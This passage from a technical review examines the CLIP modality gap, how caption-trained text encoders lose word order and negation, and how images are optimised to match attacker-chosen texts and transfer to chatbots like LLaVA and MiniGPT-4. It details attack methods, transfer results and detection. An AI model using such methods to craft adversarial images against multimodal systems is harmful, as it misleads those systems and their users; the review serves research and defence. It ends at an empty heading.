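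Sato and colleagues subtracted the bonus from the scores to check that it was responsible. Predictions became less concentrated in every collection, and accuracy improved in most of them. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although accuracy recovered only partly and the calculation ignores the final rescaling. Further training with CLIPRefine reduced the gap without the same concentration, so the problem comes from the earlier way of closing it. Sato and colleagues limit their conclusion to classification with a fixed list of labels and do not dispute that closing the gap can help with search.

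### Robustness to noise in the embeddings

Chowers and colleagues avoid this bias by changing the direction of the shift. They remove the part of the gap vector that lies along the main directions in which the texts vary, then move all the texts along what remains. The texts barely differ along this new direction, so each image keeps its nearest text and accuracy stays the same.

They prove that closing the gap in this way makes the choice of nearest text more robust to random noise in the text embeddings. Take an image and two captions, and let $p$ be the image's position measured from the midpoint between the captions. Let $w$ be the difference between the captions, pointing towards the nearer one. The image is nearer to that caption as long as $w \cdot p$ is positive. Adding independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension to both captions changes $w$ by a random vector $\eta$,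 and the score by $\eta \cdot p$. The variance of that change is

$$\text{Var}[\eta \cdot p] = 2\sigma^2\|p\|^2$$

Closing the gap shortens $p$ but leaves $w \cdot p$ unchanged, because the shift is orthogonal to $w$. The same noise then changes the score less, so it is less likely to reverse the choice. In CLIP on COCO, a typical image is about 1.10 from the average caption. Without the gap, that distance would be about 0.73, and the random change in the score would be about a third smaller.

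Experiments with several models agreed with the theorem. As the gap closed, random noise changed fewer answers, while accuracy without noise stayed the same. The models also became more robust to rounding the embeddings to a few possible values to save storage. Closing the gap also improved accuracy when the candidate answers to questions about pictures were rephrased, although rephrasing does not produce the kind of noise the theorem assumes.

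None of this protects against adversarial changes in pixels. The theorem concerns random changes to the texts while the image stays fixed. An attacker leaves the texts alone and chooses pixels that move the image embedding in a useful direction. The distance from the image embedding to the boundary between two captions is

$$\frac{w \cdot p}{\|w\|}$$

and closing the gap changes neither $w \cdot p$ nor $w$. The attacker has to move the embedding exactly as far as before. Nor does the shift make this harder to do with pixels, since it takes place after the image encoder has produced the embedding.

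Shifting the embeddings this way would not defend CLIP against altered pictures. The guarantee that accuracy stays the same holds for every image embedding, so if CLIP matches an altered picture to the wrong text before the shift, it will match it to the same wrong text afterwards. The shift would not affect a chatbot such as LLaVA, because LLaVA does not use the shared space.

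## How much of an instruction a caption-trained text encoder keeps

Closing the modality gap moves a text embedding but adds no information to it. If the text encoder has lost part of a sentence's meaning, an image embedding that exactly matches the text embedding lacks that part too. This loss matters more for instructions than for descriptions, because CLIP's text encoder learned from captions, which mostly name visible things.

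### A cup and a request to repair it

Compare "a red cup on a table" with "tell me how to repair the red cup". A photograph can express the whole description, but only parts of the instruction:

| Part of the instruction | What a picture could show |
|---|---|
| "the red cup" | The object and its colour |
| "repair" | A crack, a tube of glue, or hands joining two pieces |
| "how to" | A series of steps, which would be the answer and not the question |
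| "tell me" | Nothing, unless the picture contains written words |

A photograph of someone gluing a red cup fits the instruction "repair the red cup" no better than it fits "she repaired the red cup" or "do not repair the red cup". These sentences share most of their visible content and differ in what the writer is asking the reader to do, if anything.

A picture can get around this by including the words as text, but then the model has to read them. For this reason, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), which collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words, separates the icons that spell the word from those that only depict it.

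CLIP's training did little to make the text encoder preserve a request, since "tell me" rarely helps match a caption with its image. Some web captions are probably tutorial titles, so "how to" may affect the embedding, but most likely as a sign of what tutorial pictures look like.

### Distance and lost meaning

The distance between image and text embeddings and the loss of meaning when an instruction is embedded are separate problems, though they are easy to confuse. A text encoder could preserve every word of an instruction and still place its embedding far from all images, or it could drop the word "not" and place the embedding among them.

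Researchers test what a text embedding contains by trying to recover the sentence, or facts about it, from the embedding alone. The length of the gap vector and the results of searches over mixed images and texts are evidence about how far apart image and text embeddings are, rather than what they contain.

Many of the best-known tests instead compare an image with two or more captions and check which caption has the highest cosine similarity. A constant offset between the modalities leaves that ranking unchanged, so it can't explain a failure. A failure could occur because the difference between the captions is missing from the text embeddings or from the image embedding. The difference could also be present in both but along different directions, which would make it part of the residual mismatch.

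### Sentences as bags of words

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether CLIP distinguishes sentences that contain the same words in a different order. In one part of their ARO benchmark, CLIP had to choose between a picture's correct caption, such as "the horse is eating the grass", and a version with the two nouns swapped. It chose correctly for 63% of 23,937 pictures, where guessing would give 50%. It chose correctly 62% of the time when the wrong caption swapped two attributes, as in "the open cat and the crouched door". When the choice was between a caption and four scrambled versions, CLIP found the original 46% of the time on COCO and 59% on another collection, where guessing would give 20%.

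These results suggest that CLIP treats a sentence largely as an unordered bag of words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues then shuffled the words of every caption in a standard retrieval test, and most models lost little accuracy. A training batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so a model can reach a low contrastive loss while ignoring order. When the researchers continued CLIP's training with rearranged captions among the wrong answers, the model's score rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 46% to 86% on COCO word order.

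Part of that gain may not depend on the images. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) gave the ARO captions to language models without the images. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, outperformed the vision-language models on relations because the wrong captions often describe implausible events, such as grass eating a horse. High scores on ARO are therefore weak evidence of understanding. CLIP's low scores are still informative, since it made little use of either the image or the plausibility of the sentence.

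*Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) removed this shortcut by using computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Each test has two images and two captions, for instance a red sphere with a blue cylinder and a blue sphere with a red cylinder. A model passes only if it matches both images to the right captions and both captions to the right images. Random scores would pass about 17% of the time, but CLIP passed only 1.4% of the time. CLIP can do worse than chance because it fails whenever it scores the same caption higher for both images, even by a small margin.

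### Recovering a sentence from its embedding

None of these matching tests shows whether the text embedding lacks the information. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, tested this without images. They trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their embeddings, then applied it to 18,100 new descriptions, many of them unlikely scenes such as "a crab lifting a rhino". They counted only exact reconstructions:

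| Text encoder | Dimensions | Exact reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller version | 512 | 13.2% |
| CLIP, larger version | 768 | 28.5% |
| SBERT, trained on text alone | 768 | 41.6% |
| Encoder trained for this task | 1,024 | 92.9% |

The last row shows that a single vector can encode almost any of these sentences. CLIP's embeddings preserve less because of CLIP's training. Across the encoders from vision-language models, reconstruction succeeded for 34% of descriptions where word order mattered little, such as "a cat and a dog", and for 15.8% of those where it mattered more.

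However, a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the embedding lacks the information. With the smaller CLIP, the language model reconstructed phrases like "an orange cat" 38.2% of the time but phrases like "a cat" only 3.0% of the time. The embeddings of the simpler phrases presumably did contain the animal, but the reconstructions failed because the language model tended to invent details.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, reached a more favourable conclusion with an easier task. They trained linear classifiers to name the colour or other attribute of a given object from CLIP's embedding of a two-object description. On new combinations, the classifiers were right at least 99% of the time on all three datasets, and they scored 95% to 99% on image embeddings. Yet when CLIP had to choose between the right caption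 and one with the attributes swapped, it scored 50% to 58%, close to guessing.

Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that image and text embeddings both record which attribute belongs to which object, but in different directions. When they trained a single matrix to transform the text embeddings, the matching score rose to between 94% and 97%. This is good evidence that part of the mismatch between images and texts comes from poor alignment rather than lost meaning.

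Koishigarina and colleagues also trained a control encoder to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and a linear classifier still reached 85% on its text embeddings. CLIP's near-perfect scores are therefore less impressive than they look. The correction may also depend on training with similar scenes. When Miranda and colleagues trained a small network on CLIP's finished embeddings of everyday photographs and captions, it passed only 1.2% of their tests with computer-generated scenes. A network with access to the separate embeddings of image patches and words passed 15.1%.

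The two sets of results are compatible because a classifier picking one of eight colours needs much less information from the embedding than a language model writing the whole sentence. Recovering an instruction is closer to the harder task, since its exact wording can determine what the reader should do. All these tests used descriptions, so we can only infer how well CLIP preserves instructions, but it is unlikely to preserve them better than the captions it learned from.

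### Negation

A single "not" can reverse an instruction, but captions rarely contain one. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 0.7% of LAION-400M captions included a negation word.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. In one task, a model chooses the true description of an image from four options, some of which say that an object is absent. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On one collection of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true description only named objects that were present, but 3% of the time when it only said that an object was absent.

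CLIP does so badly because the false options name things that are in the picture. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) gives an example in which the image showed a tennis racket but no car. The right answer was that the image included no car, but CLIP gave the highest score to the statement that no tennis racket was present, because the word "no" made too little difference to the score.

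Kim and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose that images with a dog have a positive component $\alpha$ along some "dog" direction and images without one have a component of zero. Let $\beta$ be the component of the text "a cat without a dog" along the same direction. For two cat pictures that differ only in whether there is a dog,

$$s_{\text{no dog}} - s_{\text{dog}} = -\alpha\beta$$

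The text matches the right picture better than the wrong one only if $\beta$ is negative. But every image that fits the text has a dog component of zero, so pulling the text towards those images never pushes $\beta$ below zero, and at best the text embedding ignores dogs.

Kim and colleagues go too far in presenting this as a limit on any single embedding. Their theorem covers only the attraction between matching pairs, while the contrastive loss also pushes a text away from wrong images. If enough of those images contained dogs, $\beta$ could become negative. Kim and colleagues argue that such training would mostly teach a general response to the word "without", but they support this only with a rough approximation. Their argument explains why ordinary training does little to teach negation, but it doesn't show that training can't teach it.

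Tests on text alone suggest that CLIP's text encoder detects negation but preserves it poorly in the final embedding. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the difference between a caption and its negation is clearer in the middle layers than in the early or late layers. Kamath and colleagues could reconstruct only 6.8% of phrases such as "a cat that is not yawning" from the smaller CLIP model's embeddings. With a version whose text encoder was first trained on ordinary text, they could reconstruct 58.4%. The difference again suggests that training on captions causes the loss.

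### What newer encoders have improved

The table compares a small CLIP with fairly small versions of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, a similar model from 2025. The results come from Pokhrel and colleagues and Miranda and colleagues. In the SugarCrepe benchmark, the wrong caption is a fluent edit of the right one.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Newer encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right COCO image in the top five | 0.1% | 54.8% | 72.8% (SigLIP 2) |
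| The same, with a negation in the caption | 0.1% | 47.9% | 64.0% (SigLIP 2) |
| SugarCrepe, all edits | 50% | 73.0% | 84.4% (Perception Encoder) |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words only | 50% | 63.3% | 76.8% (Perception Encoder) |
| Swaps in computer-generated scenes | 17% | 1.4% | 4.5% (SigLIP 2), 8.5% (Perception Encoder) |
| Four-way negation questions | 25% | 39.3% | 27.2% (SigLIP 2) |

The newer encoders are much better at finding the right image and noticeably better at rejecting edited captions. They have barely improved on tests that depend on sentence structure, and SigLIP 2 does worse than CLIP on the negation questions. Larger models don't help either. A larger SigLIP 2 model scored 23.9% on the negation questions in Kim and colleagues' tests, and the largest Perception Encoder passed only 3.8% of the tests with computer-generated scenes.

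These models score much higher when something outside the text encoder works out the structure of the sentence. Pokhrel and colleagues used a separate program to split "a kitchen with no toaster" into "a kitchen" and a check for a toaster, which raised the small SigLIP 2 model's score on the negation questions from 27.2% to 84.3%. Miranda and colleagues matched separate phrases to separate parts of the image, which raised the pass rates to between 25% and 56%. The encoders can evidently recognise the objects, but these gains don't show that the original text embedding contained the sentence's structure.

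### Long text and abstract words

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, including the start and end markers. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 accept 64, and Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to longer captions, accepts 248. Detailed descriptions easily exceed these limits. Those in *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023) average 1,279 tokens per image. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that practically all of its long captions were too long for CLIP and SigLIP 2, and 22% to 40% were too long even for Long-CLIP.

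The useful length is even shorter. *Long-CLIP* (2024) tested CLIP with increasingly long captions and found that retrieval improved only slowly after 20 tokens. A request to repair a cup fits within 20 tokens, but an instruction with several conditions might not.

Where text appears in a caption matters even within the limit. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) took the first two sentences of detailed captions and put copies of "This is a photo." in front of them. Retrieval got worse for every encoder, especially SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Swapping the two sentences lowered SigLIP 2's accuracy by 8.5 points. Instructions often begin with words that name nothing visible, such as "tell me how to", and these words might similarly weaken the effect of the rest of the sentence on the embedding.

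Abstract words also contribute less to CLIP's similarity scores than words with a concrete visual meaning, especially nouns. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) found this by tracing the scores back to individual words, and differences in how often the words occurred in training did not explain it. In the instruction about the cup, "red" and "cup" would probably contribute most to the similarity with any image, and "tell" and "how" very little. Optimising an image towards that instruction's embedding could then achieve much of the possible increase in similarity just by making the image look more like a red cup to the encoder.

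## Experiments that place an image at a sentence's embedding

An attacker who has an encoder's weights can alter the pixels of any picture so that its embedding moves towards a sentence's. The result may be an image no camera would produce, so the distances between ordinary photographs and captions don't show how close an altered image can get. Several groups have measured that distance directly.

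### Closer than a genuine match

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) tested ImageBind, which places text, images, sounds and thermal images in one embedding space, and AudioCLIP, a similar model. Both build on versions of CLIP. The researchers paired 100 ImageNet photographs with random labels and altered each photograph to bring its embedding closer to the wrong label's embedding.

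| Image | Similarity to the label, ImageBind | Angle, ImageBind | Similarity to the label, AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with a random label | 0.09 | 85° | 0.07 |
| Photograph with its own label | 0.29 | 73° | 0.14 |
| Altered, smallest pixel change tested | 0.57 | 55° | 0.36 |
| Altered, standard pixel change | 0.96 | 17° | 0.78 |

Even the smallest change made an altered photograph about twice as similar to the wrong label as an unaltered photograph is to the right one. ImageBind chose the wrong label for 93% of the photographs after this change and for all of them after the standard change. It had labelled only 67% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

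The effect also occurs with sounds and thermal images. In ImageBind, altered sounds reached a similarity of 0.91 with wrong labels and altered thermal images reached 0.56, while genuine pairs averaged about 0.1 in both cases. Zhang, Jha and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of thermal images are harder to move partly because these images have one channel instead of three, which leaves fewer values to change.

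Zhao and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 50,000 photographs, each paired with a random COCO caption. They also had an image generator draw each caption, which gave them a picture that really showed the chosen text. They then altered the photographs in two ways, by direct alignment with the caption and by indirect alignment with the generated picture. The table gives the average similarity to the caption:

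| Encoder | Unrelated photograph | Generated picture of the text | Indirect alignment | Direct alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| CLIP, Vision Transformer | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| BLIP | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| ALBEF | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Indirect alignment gave the altered photograph almost the same similarity to the text as the generated picture had, so the photograph ended up about as far from the text as a real picture of what the text describes would be. Direct alignment brought the photograph much closer to the text than that in all five encoders.

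An image can also be matched to text that doesn't describe a scene. In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) altered photographs to match 992 very short comments from a collection of offensive language, few of which would work as captions. They succeeded every time, and the photographs looked almost unchanged, averaging at least 0.98 on a standard index of structural similarity where 1 means identical. In a harmless example, they altered pictures of a stop sign, a bridge, a building, a tunnel and a road junction so that the model matched them all to "speed limit 70".

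The 100% success rate means only that ImageBind, the model used to alter the photographs, ranked the chosen comment first. But Salman and colleagues also report that the altered images were closer to their target texts than the texts were to each other, so they were close in absolute terms too. The comments had at most three tokens. The results give no reason to think that it would be harder to align an image with a longer instruction, but the instruction's embedding might preserve less of its meaning.

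### Why the gap does not get in the way

The gap remains after training because the loss also pushes images away from wrong captions. An attacker who wants an image to match one sentence doesn't need to push it away from others. The encoders are fixed, and moving the image's embedding towards the sentence's embedding in any way, including along the gap vector, raises their similarity.

The results show that the image encoder can move an embedding along the gap vector, even though natural images hardly vary in that direction. The gap is a property of the encoder's outputs for ordinary pictures, which are a tiny part of what the encoder can produce.

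The number of pixels also helps the attacker, because many changes too small to notice can together move the embedding a long way. ImageBind maps 150,528 pixel values to an embedding with 1,024 dimensions. If the contributions of these values simply add up, each needs to contribute only about three millionths on average to raise the similarity from 0.09 to 0.57.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP so that slight changes to an image barely moved its embedding. They then optimised a grey image to match a text. Ordinary CLIP mostly produced noise, while the fine-tuned version produced pictures with recognisable features of the text, including famous paintings. The pictures were more realistic when the target was an image's embedding. Croce and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the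 modality gap makes text targets harder. The gap could matter more in an encoder like this one, where an attacker cannot easily move the embedding with small changes to the image.

### One image for many sentences

A single image can also be closer to many texts than the pictures those texts belong to. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP on ten famous paintings and their titles. The paintings had similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. One unrecognisable image scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles, and another that still resembled a natural picture scored 0.45 to 0.49.

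Freiberger and colleagues also made a single image to match 25 ImageNet categories at once. It scored higher than 99.9% of the real photographs in those categories and, on average, higher than 87% of the photographs in the other 975. They attribute this to related meanings among the category names.

There is a simpler geometric explanation, which depends on what all texts have in common. Let $\mu_y$ be the average text embedding. An image embedding that pointed in exactly this direction would have an average similarity to the texts of

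$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mu_y \cdot y_i}{\|\mu_y\|} = \|\mu_y\| = \sqrt{s_{TT}}$$

where $s_{TT}$ is again the average similarity between two random texts. In CLIP, two random COCO captions have a similarity of about 0.35, so the centre of the text region would score about 0.59 with a typical caption. A genuine photograph scores about 0.26 with its own.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues measured this in ImageBind in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024). The centre of the caption embeddings had an average similarity of 0.45 with the captions, while genuine photographs had 0.31 with their own captions. An altered image aimed at the centre reached 0.39. When they added it to a collection of 5,000 COCO images, it ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 captions. The ordinary picture that most often ranked first did so for 102 captions.

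The same approach worked poorly when the queries were pictures. In a collection of bird photographs, an altered image ranked first in only 5.5% of searches with ImageBind. Zhang, Suya and colleagues explain that images are relatively close to other images, so a similarity high enough to rank first in a text search may be too low to do so in an image search.

Both groups are partly right to link the vulnerability to the modality gap. An image at the centre of the text embeddings matches captions better than genuine pictures do because genuine pictures are far from their captions, but in CLIP the gap vector accounts for only about half of the squared distance between a picture and its caption.

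An experiment by Freiberger and colleagues fits this reading. They closed about half of the gap by moving all the image and text embeddings towards each other. The image that had beaten 99.9% of genuine photographs then beat only 3.2%, but a new image made for the shifted embeddings beat 63%. Narrowing the gap made such images less effective but did not remove the underlying weakness.

The sharp initial drop also shows that the first image was near the texts. The shift raises each image's score by an amount that depends on its coordinate along the gap vector. Genuine photographs have similar, high coordinates, while an image near the texts has a lower one, so its score rises less and it falls below them in the ranking. This effect appears only when ranking images for one text, not when ranking texts for one image, as in classification.

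### Outside the region of natural images

An image embedding can't be very close to a text's embedding and also close to those of genuine pictures of what the text describes. In ImageBind, a genuine photograph is about 73 degrees from its label, and an altered image is about 17 degrees from its target text. The angle between two embeddings is never larger than the sum of their angles to a third, so going by these averages, the altered image must be at least 56 degrees from a genuine photograph of what the target text describes.

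The gap vector gives a second check. Zhang, Suya and colleagues report average similarities in ImageBind of 0.29 between images, 0.22 between texts, and 0.01 between images and texts. These imply a gap vector with a length of

$$\sqrt{0.29 + 0.22 - 2 \times 0.01} \approx 0.70$$

If this vector were orthogonal to the variation within each group, no embedding in the ordinary image region could have a similarity above $1 - 0.70^2/2 \approx 0.76$ with any text. The altered images at 0.96 are well above this limit, so they must be outside that region. The altered images at 0.57 are below the limit, and so are those at 0.57 in CLIP, where the limit is about 0.66. Both are closer to the text than matching images usually are, but their similarity alone doesn't prove they are outside the image region.

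Other measurements, however, suggest that altered images leave the region where the embeddings of ordinary images lie. The image by Freiberger and colleagues that still looked like its original had a CLIP similarity to it of only 0.29, while two unrelated photographs typically have a similarity of about 0.47. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) also found that the embeddings of altered images move further from those of clean ones as the permitted pixel change grows.

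Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, studied the directions in which altering an image moves its embedding. The embeddings of natural images vary mostly along a few directions, and those of altered images had more of their length in directions that natural images barely use. A score based on the distance to the nearest natural images separated the two groups almost perfectly. With a convolutional CLIP model, an altered image scored higher than a natural one more than 99% of the time on all five collections tested.

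They also offer a theorem that an image far enough outside the natural region is, on average, further from random natural images than those images are from each other. Distance from the region can't guarantee this by itself, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem. For example, the centre of a ring is off the ring but is closer, on average, to the points on the ring than they are to each other.

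These images had no target text because the aim was only to move them away from their original embeddings. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also optimised them to avoid detection by this distance score, the score ranked them above ordinary images only 60% to 74% of the time with CLIP, compared with 50% for guessing. An altered image can therefore stay closer to the natural region if it doesn't have to reach a particular sentence. An image that direct alignment has brought to a similarity of 0.96 with its text can't return to the natural region without losing much of that similarity.

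### What a high similarity is worth

For ordinary photographs, a higher similarity is some evidence that the text describes the picture, but this is no longer true once someone has optimised the image for similarity. One such image scores at least 0.54 with the titles of both the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica* but shows neither painting.

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) explain that many different images have nearly the same embedding, and that some are recognisable pictures while others look like noise. Optimising the pixels without constraints usually produces noise. When they added a constraint that favours structure at several scales, optimising with CLIP produced recognisable scenes, such as a volcanic eruption in Iceland. The text embedding was a usable target in both cases, but the similarity score did not distinguish a picture of a volcano from noise. *CLIPDraw*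 (2021) had already reported images that scored highly with CLIP but looked like nonsense to people.

Other models may not recognise the target either. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested their altered photographs on a separate image classifier, it still recognised the original object in 77% of them, compared with 85% before the changes, and never recognised the target. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) likewise found that images optimised directly transfer poorly.

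Even a model that works from the same embeddings may respond differently to an altered image and a genuine one. Zhang, Jha and colleagues passed ImageBind embeddings to an image generator and used a classifier to label the results. Embeddings of unaltered photographs produced a picture with the right label 42% of the time. Altered images with a similarity of 0.26 to their target almost never produced a picture of the target, although ImageBind assigned the target label to 98% of them. The generator's success rate rose to 38% at a similarity of 0.37 and 64% at 0.96.

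A genuine photograph has a similarity of about 0.29 with its label, so 0.26 would normally indicate a reasonable match. It meant less for an altered image, probably because the generator was trained on embeddings of genuine ones. Attempts to repair altered images also rely on this difference between altered and genuine images. For example, *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) uses autoencoders to return altered images to the range of natural images before ImageBind embeds them.

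Salman and colleagues argue that their altered images will mislead any model that builds on the embeddings, because the change is in the embedding rather than in a particular classifier. This holds only for a model that receives just the final embedding, and only to the extent that the altered image's embedding matches the text's. A chatbot such as LLaVA uses patch features. Many combinations of patch features can produce the same final embedding, and direct alignment does nothing to make them resemble either the features of a picture of the target or the words of the sentence.

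## Why targets taken from images carry over better than targets taken from text

When Zhao and colleagues showed altered photographs to other models, those optimised towards a picture of the chosen caption (indirect alignment) led to answers closer to the caption than those optimised towards the caption itself (direct alignment). Direct alignment looks stronger when the encoder stays the same. In CLIP, it gave altered photographs a similarity of about 0.57 with the caption, while indirect alignment gave them only about 0.30.

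The modality gap is an obvious possible explanation, since an image's embedding has to cross it only when the target is text. But a caption and a picture of that caption differ in several other ways, any of which could affect how well an altered image transfers.

### The same captions as text and as pictures

Zhao and colleagues assigned each photograph a random COCO caption and used either the caption or an image generated from it as the target. They optimised the photographs towards these targets using public encoders such as CLIP's, then asked the tested models what the photographs contained.

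They scored each answer by its cosine similarity to the target caption, averaged over five of CLIP's text encoders:

| Tested model | Unaltered photograph | Text target | Image target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

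Any two descriptions are fairly similar in CLIP's text space, so even unaltered photographs score about 0.4, and the increase over that baseline matters more than the score itself. In MiniGPT-4, the image target raised the score by 0.105 and the text target by 0.026. In UniDiffuser, the increases were 0.298 and 0.254, so the text target did nearly as well. In LLaVA, neither target had much effect, with increases of 0.012 and 0.009.

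The largest difference is in BLIP, but it is the least certain. The text-target scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimal places under all five text encoders. Two different models are very unlikely to have scores that match this closely, so one set is probably a copying error. If BLIP's scores are the wrong ones, we don't know how well text targets worked on it. The results for MiniGPT-4 and UniDiffuser don't have this problem.

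### Why the advantage varies between models

A shared encoder could explain some of the variation. Zhao and colleagues optimised images on BLIP's encoders as well as CLIP's, so BLIP's high score with image targets may not reflect transfer to a new encoder. UniDiffuser takes in a picture partly as CLIP's final image embedding and represents captions with CLIP's text encoder. An image optimised on CLIP can therefore influence UniDiffuser through the same kind of embedding that the optimisation changed.

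This may be why text targets worked so well on UniDiffuser. BLIP instead generates captions from patch features, and direct alignment doesn't necessarily make these features resemble those of any picture. Indirect alignment doesn't guarantee this resemblance either, but its target embedding comes from a picture, so at least one set of patch features is known to go with it.

LLaVA also uses a CLIP image encoder, yet neither target had much effect on it. Altered images can affect it, though. Its score rose from 0.400 to 0.542 when Zhao and colleagues adjusted the images further using LLaVA's answers. The images optimised on other encoders evidently lacked something needed to affect LLaVA.

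*Revisiting CroPA* (2025) reports the same dependence on the encoder. Targeted transfer was notably higher between models with similar image encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and varied widely between other models. The paper attributes part of this variation to how a model combines images with text, and advises against comparing targeted success rates across different model designs.

The connector is one such design difference. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts LLaVA's simple mapping with BLIP-2's connector, which uses learned queries to select and combine visual information before passing it to the language model. An altered image could have the intended effect on the features one connector uses but little effect on those another uses.

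Yet a model's response to text targets also depends on how the researchers optimised the images. When Wang and colleagues used a text target alone, the scores were 0.665 for UniDiffuser, 0.751 for BLIP-2 and 0.513 for LLaVA. BLIP-2, which had hardly responded to text targets in the earlier comparison, scored highest here. Adding image targets raised the scores to 0.755, 0.784 and 0.611. These results don't show how well image targets work alone, but they do show that text targets can transfer to other models.

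### What indirect alignment gains

The case for indirect alignment depends on different models broadly agreeing about which pictures are alike. Suppose someone alters a photograph so that its CLIP embedding moves towards that of a picture of a luggage cart. Another model has different embeddings, but it would also recognise the picture as a luggage cart. If the two models do broadly agree, the change should also move the photograph's embedding in the other model some way towards that of the picture.

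There is less reason to expect a text target to carry over to other models. Part of the path from an image embedding to a text embedding runs along the gap vector, whose direction depends partly on the encoders' random starting weights. A pixel change that moves an image along CLIP's gap vector may therefore have no equivalent effect in another model.

An altered image may also reach high similarity with the chosen caption in CLIP largely by moving towards texts in general. The centre of CLIP's text region has a similarity of about 0.59 with a typical caption, so an image could reach 0.57 this way while gaining little that another model could match to that particular caption.

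Indirect alignment avoids the offset, but it relies on similarities between image embeddings, which mix a picture's main subject with its setting and style.

### What the stand-in picture costs

That mixture causes problems when the picture is used in place of a sentence. A generated picture of a luggage cart must have a background, a viewpoint and a particular design of cart, even if the caption mentions none of these. Optimising towards the picture's embedding makes these details part of the target.

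In one example from *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement*, by Huang, Luo and colleagues, the target caption described a luggage cart topped with lots of luggage. After optimisation towards a generated picture, the tested model instead described a sailboat's mast and rigging with a distorted cityscape. The paper attributes the cityscape to the background of the target picture. In another example, the target was a red fire hydrant, and the model described industrial pipes and a fence in an urban setting.

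Wang and colleagues point out that a single picture shows only one possible appearance of what a text describes. A picture of a dog, for example, shows just one of the many breeds and settings that would fit a caption about a dog. An image optimised towards that picture may therefore depend on details that another model treats differently.

Indirect alignment also has a fairly easy task in both comparisons with captions, because COCO captions describe scenes that an image generator can draw. An instruction such as the request to repair a cup is harder, because no picture without written words fully expresses it, and indirect alignment can't add meaning that the stand-in picture lacks.

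### When text and image guidance conflict

Huang and colleagues measured how often the two kinds of target require conflicting changes. For each of 200 photographs, they calculated the pixel changes that would most quickly bring it closer to the target text and to a generated picture of that text. They counted a conflict when the cosine between the two changes was negative. They took these measurements while moving the photographs towards both targets at once.

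The changes conflicted for 15.5% of the photographs at the start of the optimisation, 76.5% halfway through and 83.5% at the end. The average cosine fell from 0.27 to -0.20. Huang and colleagues suggest that the optimisation first establishes the broad subject, on which the text and the picture agree, and then increasingly reproduces visual details that are irrelevant to the text or conflict with it.

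Irrelevant detail is a plausible cause, but the figures don't establish it. Conflict would also increase with any two targets that are some distance apart. Let $x$ be the embedding of the altered image, $u$ that of the target picture and $t$ that of the target text. On the sphere, the directions that most quickly increase the two similarities are

$$u - (x \cdot u)\,x \qquad \text{and} \qquad t - (x \cdot t)\,x$$

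and their dot product is

$$u \cdot t - (x \cdot u)(x \cdot t)$$

The directions toward the two targets conflict once the product of the image's similarities to them exceeds the similarity between the targets. In CLIP, a generated picture and its caption have a similarity of about 0.31. An unrelated photograph might have a similarity of 0.47 with the picture and 0.14 with the caption. The product is 0.07, which is below 0.31, so the directions initially agree. If both similarities rose to 0.60, the product would be 0.36 and the directions would conflict.

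When the image embedding lies on the shortest path between the two targets, moving towards one means moving directly away from the other. This would also be true if the targets were two different pictures of the same luggage cart. The modality gap makes conflict start earlier because it lowers the similarity between the picture and the caption. Huang and colleagues measured changes in pixels, and the encoder can alter the angles between those changes, so the formula is only a guide, but the rise to 83.5% could still come from the gap, from irrelevant detail or from both.

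### What the text still contributes

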